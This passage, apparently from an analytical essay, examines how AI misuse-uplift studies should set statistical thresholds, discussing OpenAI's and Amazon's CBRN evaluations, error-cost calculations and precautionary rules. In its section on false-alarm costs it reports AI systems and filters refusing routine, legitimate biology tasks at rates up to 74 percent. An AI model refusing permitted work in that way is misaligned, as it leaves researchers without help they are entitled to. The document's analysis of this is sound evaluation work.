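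He is right that 50 tests were a poor way to answer that question. But accuracy was one of five measures, and OpenAI did not name it as the main outcome. It also showed the largest gain among experts, so choosing it after seeing the results raises the chance of a false positive. A fair analysis could have tested total accuracy once in each cohort, with a threshold of 0.025. That analysis would have missed a large effect 19 percent of the time. Without the p-value, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the experts' result would have met the threshold.

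Marcus also points out that on all five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10. He compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance, and calls the result significant even by that crude measure. But the five results were not independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to be more able, it would tend to lead on all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five about one time in six even if the model gave no uplift.

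Marcus's most alarming figure comes from a single task, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. He calls this a fourfold increase in the chance of success. Barnard's test, which OpenAI used for such counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.12. There were ten comparisons of this kind, across five tasks and two cohorts, and picking out a striking one is close to what the correction is meant to prevent.

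Other objections hold up well. Groups of 25 are small, and a null result from them does not prove that there is no effect. The threshold of 8 was arbitrary, and reducing a ten-point score to pass or fail discards information. The scoring had already discarded some because, as Walsh notes, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, but an appendix names it.

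Marcus proposed a follow-up study with more experts and one preregistered test, which the researchers would commit to publicly before collecting data. This is better than reanalysing the first study, because a single test chosen in advance needs no correction.

### What drug regulators do about side effects

Dropping corrections altogether would not work either, because a developer that acted on any significant result among 50 independent tests would raise an alarm about nearly every harmless model.

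Drug regulators have long faced the same problem with side effects. A trial may record dozens of symptoms and laboratory values, any of which could point to a dangerous effect. EMEA, the European regulator, calls adjusting for multiple tests "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when researchers use the tests to flag possible risks. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline, accepts adjustment when researchers formally test for side effects, but says that misses are usually of more concern than false alarms. The American FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) is stricter and applies the agency's usual rules on multiple tests to safety outcomes that are part of a planned set of formal hypotheses.

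These positions are compatible if a flag and a conclusion lead to different actions. A flag prompts a closer look, and EMEA advises judging its plausibility by what is already known about the drug. For an AI model, an uncorrected p-value of 0.02 on one task could justify a larger trial of that task without justifying a public claim that the model is dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to correct leniently and publish both raw and corrected p-values, which lets readers apply either standard.

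### Corrections that cost less power

The simplest way to keep corrections from hiding uplift is to name one main outcome before the study starts and treat everything else as supporting evidence. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* says that reducing the number of tests is sometimes preferable to correcting for them. But the researchers may choose the wrong outcome.

Researchers can also combine several outcomes into a single score. Suppose a model raises scores on each of five tasks by half a standard deviation, scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, and there are again 25 people per group. Five separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would all miss the uplift about 38 percent of the time, while one test of the average score would miss it about 26 percent of the time. Averaging helps because it cancels out some of the chance variation on individual tasks.

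But if the model gives a large boost of 0.8 standard deviations on one task and none on the others, averaging dilutes the effect. The combined test would then miss the uplift 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the corrected test of that task. The FDA similarly warns that a combined outcome in a drug trial can mislead if the treatment mainly affects the least important part of it. In a weapons study, the most important part may be the one step that usually stops people, so researchers who use an average should also test that step separately.

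If the outcomes have a natural order of importance, researchers can test them in that order, each at the full 5 percent level, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, but the conclusions depend heavily on the order. The FDA gives the example of a first outcome with a p-value of 0.59 and a second with 0.001. Under this method the second result doesn't count, even though a Bonferroni correction would have accepted it.

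The Holm method checks p-values in order from smallest to largest. With 50 tests, it compares the first with 0.05/50, the second with 0.05/49, and so on until one is above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and finds at least as many effects. But it would not have changed OpenAI's result, because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, and none of OpenAI's p-values fell below that.

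The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings instead of the chance of having any. With 50 tests, it allows the tenth-smallest p-value to be as high as 0.01, so ten results at that level would all count, while Bonferroni would count none of them. This makes it suitable for testing a model that helps a little with many things. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), an experiment on people working with AI, had 25 comparisons for each outcome and used this method because a correction like Bonferroni would "materially increase the risk of false negatives."

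### Amazon's rule

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study with a decision rule fixed in advance. Amazon had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, some of them using a model it had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

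Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group planned with the model and another without it. The third planned without it on the first day, then used it to revise the same plans on the second. This let Amazon measure whether the model helped people write new plans and improve existing ones.

Under the rule for "material uplift," the gain on at least one measure had to be significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10 percent of that measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised plans.

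An overall finding of uplift required the model to meet three further criteria. Experts had to rate at least 10 percent of its instruction as expert-level. More than 70 percent of the plans made with the model had to involve usable technical instructions from it. Experts' estimates of the plans' chances of success had to exceed thresholds based on how often real plots had succeeded.

### How joint requirements multiply misses

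Requiring a study to succeed on several tests makes false alarms rarer, but the study can then miss uplift by failing on any one of them. FDA gives the example of two independent tests that each have 80 percent power. Both succeed only 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the miss rate rises from 20 to 36 percent. It would be 49 percent with three such tests and 59 percent with four. According to EMEA, if the tests are not independent, the miss rate is at worst the sum of the separate miss rates, which is 40 percent for two such tests.

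Amazon's two comparisons are probably more likely to detect or miss a real effect together than independent comparisons would be, because both use the third group's first-day plans as a baseline. If those plans were poor by chance, the model would look better in both comparisons. With 80 percent power on each, the chance that at least one misses a real effect would lie between 20 percent and the 36 percent expected if they were independent.

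The correction makes 80 percent power hard to reach, though. Judging by the list of measures, each radiological plan received about 24 grades. If the 5 percent false-positive rate is split across 24 tests, the comparison of new plans (35 with the model and 85 without) would miss an uplift of half a standard deviation on a given measure about 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single uncorrected test. The study would have more chances to detect uplift from a model that helped on many measures.

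If the true gain is exactly 10 percent of the range, the observed gain will fall short of the 10 percent requirement about half the time, however many people take part. The required observed gain should therefore be smaller than the smallest effect of concern. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Amazon's rule would have required 0.9, so the result would have narrowly fallen short even without a significance test.

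Requiring uplift on both new and revised plans is also doubtful, because an attacker needs only one of the two kinds of help. Gupta and colleagues argue that the requirement gives confidence that an improvement is real. They also report that in at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. If the model improved new plans but made existing ones worse, an attacker who learned this could use it only to write new plans. In the chemical domain, the model improved revised plans on operational measures, such as avoiding detection, but the domain did not meet the requirement.

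All four domains easily passed the two further criteria on instruction, so those could not have caused any misses here. The criterion based on past plots was more selective, and its thresholds differed widely between domains. Experts gave the radiological plans a 23 percent chance of delivering a weapon, well above the threshold of 7 percent. They gave the chemical plans 11 percent, which would have passed the radiological threshold but was far below the chemical threshold of 55 percent. The chemical threshold was high because more than half of past chemical plots had got that far. Success rates in past plots do not measure how much a model adds, so this criterion could hide a large uplift in a domain where attackers have often succeeded without AI.

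### The case for strict rules fixed in advance

Amazon's rule still flagged the radiological domain, the only one that met the requirements for both material uplift and likely success. Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon trained it on examples targeting the problem and updated the content filter.

A rule fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. OpenAI had not decided beforehand how large a gain would be worrying, so it could later say only that the meaning of 0.88 points was uncertain. Amazon had much less room to argue because it had set its threshold in advance. A strict rule also makes an alarm more credible to the people who must delay a product because of it, since a result that is still significant after correction is unlikely to be luck. Requiring a minimum gain prevents a very large study from raising an alarm over a trivial difference.

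Most of these advantages come from choosing the rule beforehand, and a company can commit to a lenient rule as firmly as to a strict one. It can also set two thresholds in advance, one for further investigation and a higher one for a confirmed finding. Gupta and colleagues recommend separating preliminary signals from confirmed findings, and they list follow-up work for the chemical, biological and nuclear domains, none of which met the full rule. Readers can therefore see the near misses, which would have been hidden if Amazon had published only a pass or fail for each domain.

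A strict rule is least convincing when a developer uses it to clear a model. After the changes, Amazon retested the model with the same framework and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The changes may well have worked, but Gupta and colleagues describe the original radiological result as only slightly above the threshold. A model whose true uplift is right at a threshold will fall below it in about half of retests even if nothing has changed.

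## How would the costs of the two errors set the error rates?

A developer who knew how likely uplift was and how bad each error would be could calculate the best error rates. In the invented trial with 75 people per arm, the conventional 5 percent false-alarm rate is best only if a false alarm counts about three times as much as a miss, after weighting each by its probability. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the best false-alarm rate is 42 percent. Published estimates of the harm from AI-assisted attacks differ so widely that they could support almost any false-alarm rate, from under 1 percent to over 90 percent.

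### From costs to a cutoff

After an uplift study, a developer either applies safeguards or releases the model without them. Safeguards here include anything that restricts the model, from a content filter to a delayed release. Measured against the right choice in each case, the expected loss is

P(uplift) × β × cost of a miss + P(no uplift) × α × cost of a false alarm.

P(uplift) is the probability, before the study, that the model gives uplift of the size that matters. The first term is the expected loss from misses, and the second is the expected loss from false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence to conclude that there is uplift increases the first term and decreases the second.

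To find the best bar, take a single possible result, such as a gap of 8 percentage points between the arms. If the developer sees this result and leaves safeguards off, the expected loss is the probability that uplift is real, given the result, times the cost of a miss. If the developer applies them, it is the probability that there is no uplift, given the result, times the cost of a false alarm. The developer should pick the smaller loss. By Bayes' rule, the odds of uplift after the study are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if uplift is real than if it is not. Safeguards are therefore the better choice whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than

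K = [P(no uplift) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(uplift) × cost of a miss].

K is the strength of evidence for uplift that the developer should require before applying safeguards. It equals the odds against uplift before the study, divided by the cost ratio (how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm). If uplift has a 10 percent chance of being real, the odds against it are 9 to 1. If a miss is also 90 times as bad as a false alarm, K is 9/90, or 1/10, and the developer should apply safeguards unless the study provides evidence of at least 10 to 1 against uplift.

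Suppose that the model in the invented trial adds either 15 points to the success rate or nothing. A gap of 7.5 points is halfway between, so it is equally probable in both cases and its likelihood ratio is 1. Under the bell-curve approximation, the gap needed for a finding of uplift is 7.5 + 2.69 × ln K points, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table compares the study with the better of two policies that need no study, applying safeguards to every model or applying them to none.

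| K | Observed gap needed, in percentage points | False-alarm rate (α) | Miss rate (β) | Expected loss saved by the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.2 | 4% | 28% | 57% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| 1/10 | 1.3 | 42% | 1.6% | 43% |
| 1/100 | −4.9 | 78% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 1/1000 | −11.1 | 96% | 0.002% | 2% |

The non-significant result described earlier (15 successes against 9) was a gap of 8 points. That is slightly closer to 15 points than to 0, which makes it slight evidence for uplift, so a developer with K at 1 should apply safeguards.

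By the same formula, the conventional α of 0.05 is best in this trial if K is about 3, and an α of 0.005 is best if K is about 27. Cohen's method of dividing one error rate by the other gave nearly 5 and about 117 for the same two thresholds. Those figures are too high because the best threshold depends on how fast the miss rate rises as α falls, which the ratio of the two rates does not measure.

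The real uplift could be 5 points or 40, and a larger uplift would presumably do more harm. A fuller calculation would average over all possible sizes, but it would need a probability and an estimate of the harm for each.

### When the study stops mattering

As misses are given more weight, the best test comes to flag nearly everything. At K = 1/100, the developer should apply safeguards unless people with the model do at least 4.9 points worse than people without it. The threshold is below zero because about one trial in 110 of a model that truly adds 15 points would show no gap or a negative one, which is too often if misses count a hundred times as much as false alarms.

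A test that flags 78 percent of harmless models seldom changes what the developer does. Compared with always applying safeguards, it reduces the expected cost of false alarms by only 13 percent, and by 2 percent at K = 1/1000. Relative to the loss at stake, the study is most useful when K is 1 and the developer would otherwise have no reason to prefer either policy.

Lakens, a psychologist who writes about statistics, describes a cost-benefit analysis by Field and colleagues (2004), in conservation biology, of whether to intervene when a koala population may be declining. The best α was 1, the highest possible value, which means assuming a decline and intervening whatever the data show.

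A small study with a conventional threshold can be worse than no study. If a developer uses α = 0.05 in the invented trial and K is below about 1/4, misses add more expected loss than the study saves by avoiding false alarms, so the developer would do better to ignore the study and always apply safeguards. Following the conventional test leads to an expected loss 2.4 times that of always applying safeguards at K = 1/10, and 24 times at K = 1/100.

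Real trials may influence a good decision even less than the invented one does. If 6.6 percent of people succeed unaided, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and the model might double that, a trial with 75 people per arm saves only about 7 percent at K = 1/10, compared with 43 percent in the table. The laboratory trial found four successes with LLMs and five without. Using the best-fitting baseline in each case, that result is about 2.6 times as probable if the models had no effect as if they doubled the success rate. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still give a doubling a probability of about 28 percent.

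Forecasters also treated the result as modest evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 65 of them to estimate the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, before and after they learned the result. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

### What a larger sample buys

The next table shows the share of the expected loss that the invented trial saves at three sizes, compared with always applying safeguards. The trial uses the best cutoff for each size.

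| K | 75 per arm | 150 per arm | 300 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 43% | 74% | 95% |
| 1/100 | 13% | 50% | 87% |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 25% | 75% |

At K = 1/100, doubling the sample raises the saving from 13 to 50 percent. The best false-alarm rate falls from 78 to 39 percent, while the miss rate stays at about 0.1 percent. Researchers can then clear many of the harmless models that they would have had to flag with the smaller sample.

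Suppose that a false alarm costs $1 billion and the chance of uplift is 50%. Always applying safeguards then has an expected cost of $500 million. The trial with 75 people per arm saves about $67 million of this, and the trial with 150 per arm saves about $250 million. The additional saving of about $183 million is presumably far more than another 150 participants would cost. A developer who finds precautionary safeguards expensive therefore has a strong reason to pay for a large study.

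### Minimising errors or balancing them

Statisticians and scientists in other fields have proposed setting α in much this way. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) starts with the average of α and β. The researcher chooses the smallest effect worth detecting, calculates β for many values of α, and picks the α that gives the lowest average. If a false alarm is C times as costly as a miss, the researcher instead minimises (Cα + β)/(C + 1). Researchers who know the prior probabilities can also weight the two errors by those, which gives the expected-loss rule above.

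Mudge and colleagues tried this on a study of whether tadpoles had recovered in lakes after biologists removed the trout. The study compared three such lakes with eight that had never held fish and found no significant difference (p = 0.14). With α at 0.05, it had a 49 percent chance of missing even a large difference. The best α was between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the size of the effect, and at any of those values the result would have been significant. But for a small effect, even the best α gave an average error of 44 percent, not much better than tossing a coin, and they judged that the study had too few lakes to support any strong conclusion.

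The opposite adjustment was best for a more powerful study, which compared crop yields on three soils with ten fields of each. The best α was 0.7 percent if a false alarm was four times as serious as a miss, 1.4 percent if the two were equally serious, and 2.8 percent if a miss was four times as serious. All three are below 5 percent because the study had about a 99 percent chance of detecting the effect of interest, which left room for a stricter threshold. Serious misses therefore justify a high false-alarm rate only when the study is also weak.

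Mudge and colleagues would treat the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. In an example that resembles misuse testing, they describe a natural resource company that designs an environmental impact study too weak to detect anything but extreme damage, then applies the usual α of 5 percent. Their method has a weakness in this setting because it calculates α after the data are in, using the observed variability. A company that could also choose the cost ratio at that point could pick one that gives the conclusion it wants. It should commit to the ratio beforehand, along with the smallest effect of concern, which Mudge and colleagues already require researchers to fix in advance.

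*Justify Your Alpha* (2022), a primer by Maximilian Maier and Daniel Lakens, offers researchers a choice between minimising the combined error rate and balancing the two errors. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025), the guide to the primer's software, works through a study with 64 people per group and a medium effect. If half of the effects were real, 2,000 such studies would produce 250 errors at the conventional rates of 5 percent for false alarms and 20 percent for misses, and 222 errors at rates of 10 and 12 percent. If a false alarm is four times as serious as a miss, minimising gives rates of 3.3 and 25 percent, while balancing gives Cohen's 5 and 20. If an effect such as uplift is four times as likely to be real as not, and the errors are equally serious, the best false-alarm rate (α) is about 25 percent and the miss rate is about 5 percent.

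Balancing means making the expected losses from misses and false alarms equal. This seems fair, and in that example it gives nearly the same total loss as minimising. It works badly when misses are very harmful. In the invented trial at K = 1/10, balancing gives an α of 31 percent and a β of 3.1 percent, with an expected loss about 8 percent above the minimum. At K = 1/100, it gives an α of 57 percent and a β of 0.6 percent, and the expected loss is 14 percent higher than from always applying safeguards. A developer worried about catastrophe should therefore minimise the total expected loss, because equal losses are no advantage if both are large.

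Either method needs a prior probability, even if nobody states one. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) distinguishes a local optimum, which minimises the summed cost of the two errors at an assumed effect size, from a global one, which also accounts for how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Leaving out the prior probability amounts to assuming even odds. If the real chance of uplift is 10 percent, that assumption makes K nine times too small and leads to far too many alarms. *The quest for an optimal alpha* (Miller and Ulrich, 2019) likewise found that the best α depends on many characteristics of the research area, and that in some realistic cases it is close to the conventional 5 percent.

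### Drug trials with thresholds set by disease

The best-developed application comes from medicine, where researchers can estimate the costs from health records. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best false-alarm rate (α) for trials of drugs against 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. In these trials, a false alarm means approving a useless drug with side effects, and a miss means rejecting a drug that works. The usual one-sided α is 2.5 percent. They found that the best α was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

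An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the method in detail. It scores each disease for severity from 0 to 1, using deaths and years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on the same scale. The calculation assumes that every drug has an even chance of working, so K is the side-effect score divided by the disease score. That is about 1/10 for pancreatic cancer (0.07/0.71) and 1.4 for prostate cancer (0.07/0.05).

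At K = 1/10, the invented uplift trial needs an α of 42 percent, while the pancreatic cancer trial needs only 28 percent and has a miss rate of about 1.2 percent. The cancer trial is designed to detect a much smaller effect, but with 1,027 patients per arm, its estimate is more precise relative to that effect than the uplift trial's estimate is relative to its 15-point effect.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what severity of disease would justify the usual thresholds. A trial with an α of 2.5 percent and 90 percent power would suit a disease with a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 on their list.

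They chose the size of the trial along with the threshold. Each extra patient makes the trial more precise but delays a drug that might work, so the best trial for a deadly disease can be smaller than the best trial for a mild one. In uplift testing, the harm from delay depends on what the developer does in the meantime. Safeguards that stay on while the researchers recruit more people block some useful work, but if the model is already public without safeguards, waiting prolongs whatever danger exists.

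The medical method depends on data that misuse testing lacks. Hospitals record how many people die of pancreatic cancer each year, but there is no similar record of epidemics caused by people using AI.

### What a miss costs

The cost of a miss is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus what the safeguards would have cost, so it is not the same as the death toll of an epidemic. To estimate it, one needs to know how much the model's uplift raises the chance of an attack, how many people an attack would kill, and how much of the added risk safeguards would remove.

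*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate risk from a trial result. It considers only epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Righetti assumes a trial in which the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza rises from 1 to 11 percent with AI. He also assumes that AI helps them write satisfactory plans for an attack. His model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would not stop, the share who would try, the chance that a release would become an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

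On these assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a figure used by the U.S. Federal Emergency Management Agency, the extra 12,000 deaths equal about $100 billion a year. If AI could also help discover dangerous new viruses, the increase would be 50,000 deaths a year, or about $440 billion.

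The number of people capable of making a virus grows elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk grows only sevenfold because other obstacles remain. Part of the increase in risk comes from assuming that more people would try if they expected to succeed, which no uplift trial can test. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year.

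Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The experts alone expected deaths to rise from 5,000 to 7,000, although they thought the chance of an epidemic would triple. Those two results are hard to reconcile, probably because each is a separate median across only six people. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. His own 90 percent range for deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

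Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys had not seen Righetti's estimates. Their median estimate for the probability of a major outbreak was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 0.7 percent if a future trial found 25 percent of people succeeding with LLMs and 5 percent without. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is about half of his. Before the original trial's result came out, a quarter of the forecasters put the probability of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 percent or more.

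Safeguards would remove only part of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert thought that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The median estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but an AI developer controls only the first.

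Existing safeguards may achieve much less. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI systems on 46 fictional research tasks that concealed a biological hazard, and individual systems refused between 1 and 62 percent of them. If safeguards would have stopped only half of the extra attacks, the cost of a miss halves and K doubles. The sensible response to weak safeguards is to improve them, even though this calculation appears to give their developer less reason to apply them.

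The harm from a miss also depends on how long the mistake goes uncorrected and whether people can get the same help elsewhere. If a later study corrects the mistake within six months, the public faces the added risk for at most six months. If another unrestricted model already provides the same help, safeguards on this one prevent less harm.

### What a false alarm costs

After a false alarm, users lose some of the benefits of a harmless model, and the company pays to build and run safeguards it did not need.

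Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives an idea of the benefits at stake. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, at launch, the company diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate many legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. An update in August cut diverted biology queries by about 85 percent, but professional research in areas such as virology and drug development remained restricted.

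Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so this was not a false alarm in the sense of an uplift study. The blocked questions about lab results and symptoms were a side effect of a decision Anthropic thought correct. But they show how a false alarm would burden users of a harmless model, and how much that burden depends on the filter's precision. A precise filter reduces the burden of a false alarm, which lowers K and justifies a more cautious test.

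Some products also block far more legitimate work than others. On 61 routine tasks that *BioSecBench-Refusal* adapted from published research, refusal rates ranged from 7 percent, which a biologist can work around, to 74 percent, which makes the tool mostly unusable. Most systems refused routine work more often than the concealed hazards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary of the benchmark, suggests that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology. A filter in front of GPT-5.5 blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4 percent after working on them.

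Neither source converts these losses into money or lives. Some of the delayed research would have saved lives, so a full account would count deaths from both errors. But refused users can often turn to a weaker model, as they did with Fable 5, and then they lose only the difference in value between the two models.

### How far K moves

The next table gives the best α for the invented trial under each estimate of harm and two sets of assumptions. In the first set, uplift has a 50 percent chance of being real and a false alarm costs $1 billion a year. In the second, the chance is 10 percent and the cost is $10 billion a year. The false-alarm costs are guesses for illustration. Both sets also assume that a life is worth $8.75 million and that safeguards would prevent all the added deaths.

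| Estimate of added harm | Added deaths a year | K and best α, first assumptions | K and best α, second assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, fivefold uplift | 400 or more | 1/3.5; 26% | 26; 0.5% |
| Righetti's six expert reviewers | 2,000 | 1/18; 51% | 5.1; 3% |
| All eleven of his reviewers | 6,000 | 1/53; 69% | 1.7; 8% |
| Righetti | 12,000 | 1/105; 79% | 0.86; 13% |
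| Righetti, if AI also helps discover viruses | 50,000 | 1/440; 92% | 1/5; 30% |

K varies by a factor of more than 10,000, and the best α ranges from 0.5 to 92 percent. One developer could release a model and another restrict it, based on the same trial data and the same decision rule, if they used different values of K.

The figure of 400 in the top row is a minimum. It multiplies the added 0.4 percentage points by 100,000 deaths, but the forecasters were predicting outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same change in probability would mean 10,000 added deaths a year, close to his own figure. Most of the gap between the two sources therefore comes from the assumed death toll, which no uplift study measures, and they disagree less than the table suggests about how much uplift raises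 the chance of an epidemic.

The probability of uplift is just as hard to estimate, and it changes with each generation of models. After seeing the result of the laboratory trial, forecasters expected only 7 percent of the LLM group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030, so they evidently thought a fivefold uplift was unlikely. But forecasters in this field have underestimated AI progress before. In the 2025 survey, most expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 also suggests that the chance of significant uplift from a leading model is now well above 10 percent, at least for some users.

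Better data could narrow the range of K for some kinds of misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts can estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks from decades of recorded incidents, but for biological attacks they must reason about events that have never happened. A developer could therefore probably defend a much narrower range of K for a hacking study than for a biological one.

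We can also use the formula to work out what someone must believe to defend the usual threshold. In the invented trial, an α of 5 percent is best when K is about 3. With Righetti's estimate of harm and a 10 percent chance of uplift, K is that high only if a false alarm costs about $35 billion a year. With the lowest estimate in the table and the same chance of uplift, a false alarm would need to cost only about $1.2 billion.

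## What if the harm is so large or uncertain that the calculation always says to act?

A developer who cannot settle on a value for K, the strength of evidence for uplift required before applying safeguards, could instead adopt a precautionary default and apply safeguards unless the evidence rules out the danger. This is reasonable if the safeguards impose little burden, are easy to remove, and respond to a credible threat. Withholding a model on the same grounds is much harder to justify, because withholding can also lead to deaths. Fisheries scientists had a similar argument decades ago, after researchers had treated surveys too weak to detect harm as evidence of safety.

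### Weak and strong precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions of the idea "better safe than sorry." The best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures when an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one argument for doing nothing, but it doesn't require any particular action.

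A group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

In uplift testing, the weak version would stop a developer from leaving safeguards off just because uplift hasn't been proven. The strong version would keep safeguards on until a study showed that any uplift was below the smallest effect of concern.

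Toxicologists use precautionary defaults. They take a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for humans. The factor is a safety margin, not a claim that humans are exactly 100 times as sensitive, and they can replace it when they have better data. Similarly, a developer can filter questions about biology without claiming that the model is dangerous.

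### Maximin and minimax regret

Minimising expected loss requires probabilities, but two other decision rules do not. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an outcome is than the best one available in the same circumstances.

Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion a year in lost benefits and unrestricted uplift would do $100 billion of harm a year, which is about what Righetti estimated. The table gives the loss in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

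| | No real uplift | Real uplift, safeguards work | Real uplift, safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 101 (1) |
| Release without safeguards | 0 (0) | 100 (99) | 100 (0) |

If safeguards are certain to work, the last column doesn't apply. The worst loss is then 1 with safeguards and 100 without, and the largest regret is 1 with safeguards and 99 without, so a developer following either rule would apply safeguards even if the chance of uplift was one in a million. A developer minimising the expected loss would apply them only if the chance was above 1 percent.

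If safeguards might fail, maximin and minimax regret disagree. The worst loss is now $101 billion with safeguards and $100 billion without, so a developer using maximin would leave them off to save $1 billion if a disaster happens. The largest regret is still $1 billion with safeguards and $99 billion without, so a developer using minimax regret would apply them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same disagreement in an example about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but the lake might also recover without it or die despite it, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours adding it, but maximin does not, because the worst outcome of adding it is a dead lake and harmed animals. Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule. Because no filter is certain to work, maximin would reject any filter that has a drawback,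 which makes Hansson's view hard to accept for AI. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret, which can favour precautions that might not work if the possible damage is large enough.

Maximin also ignores how much people might gain from an option, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, and the threats must be realistic. The options it rejects must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable, and the decision-makers must care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.

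Misuse of AI in biology probably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the last depends on the precaution. People may care little about losing some chatbot answers if that prevents an epidemic, but they would care a lot about losing years of medical research. Safeguards may also fail to guarantee an acceptable minimum, because an attack could still happen with them in place.

### How fisheries scientists dealt with low power

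The argument that environmental regulators should worry more about misses predates the debate about power. The economist Talbot Page made it in 1978, according to Adelman (2004) in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*. Page reasoned that wrongly judging a substance harmless can lead to catastrophe, while wrongly judging it catastrophic only means losing its modest benefits.

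In *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management* (1990), the fisheries scientist Randall Peterman reports that among fisheries papers with at least one null result, 98 percent gave neither the miss rate nor the power. In 52 percent, the researchers drew conclusions as if the null hypothesis were true.

Some monitoring programmes could easily have missed even severe damage. Antcliffe (1992), in *Impact Assessment and Environmental Monitoring*, describes a programme that tracked young white perch in the Hudson River to see whether a power plant was reducing their numbers. Nineteen years of data, about half the plant's expected life, would give only a 50 percent chance of detecting a halving in the number of young fish, and a hundred years would give at most a 55 percent chance. With ten years of data, the number would have to fall by 78 percent for the programme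 to have a 75 percent chance of detecting the decline.

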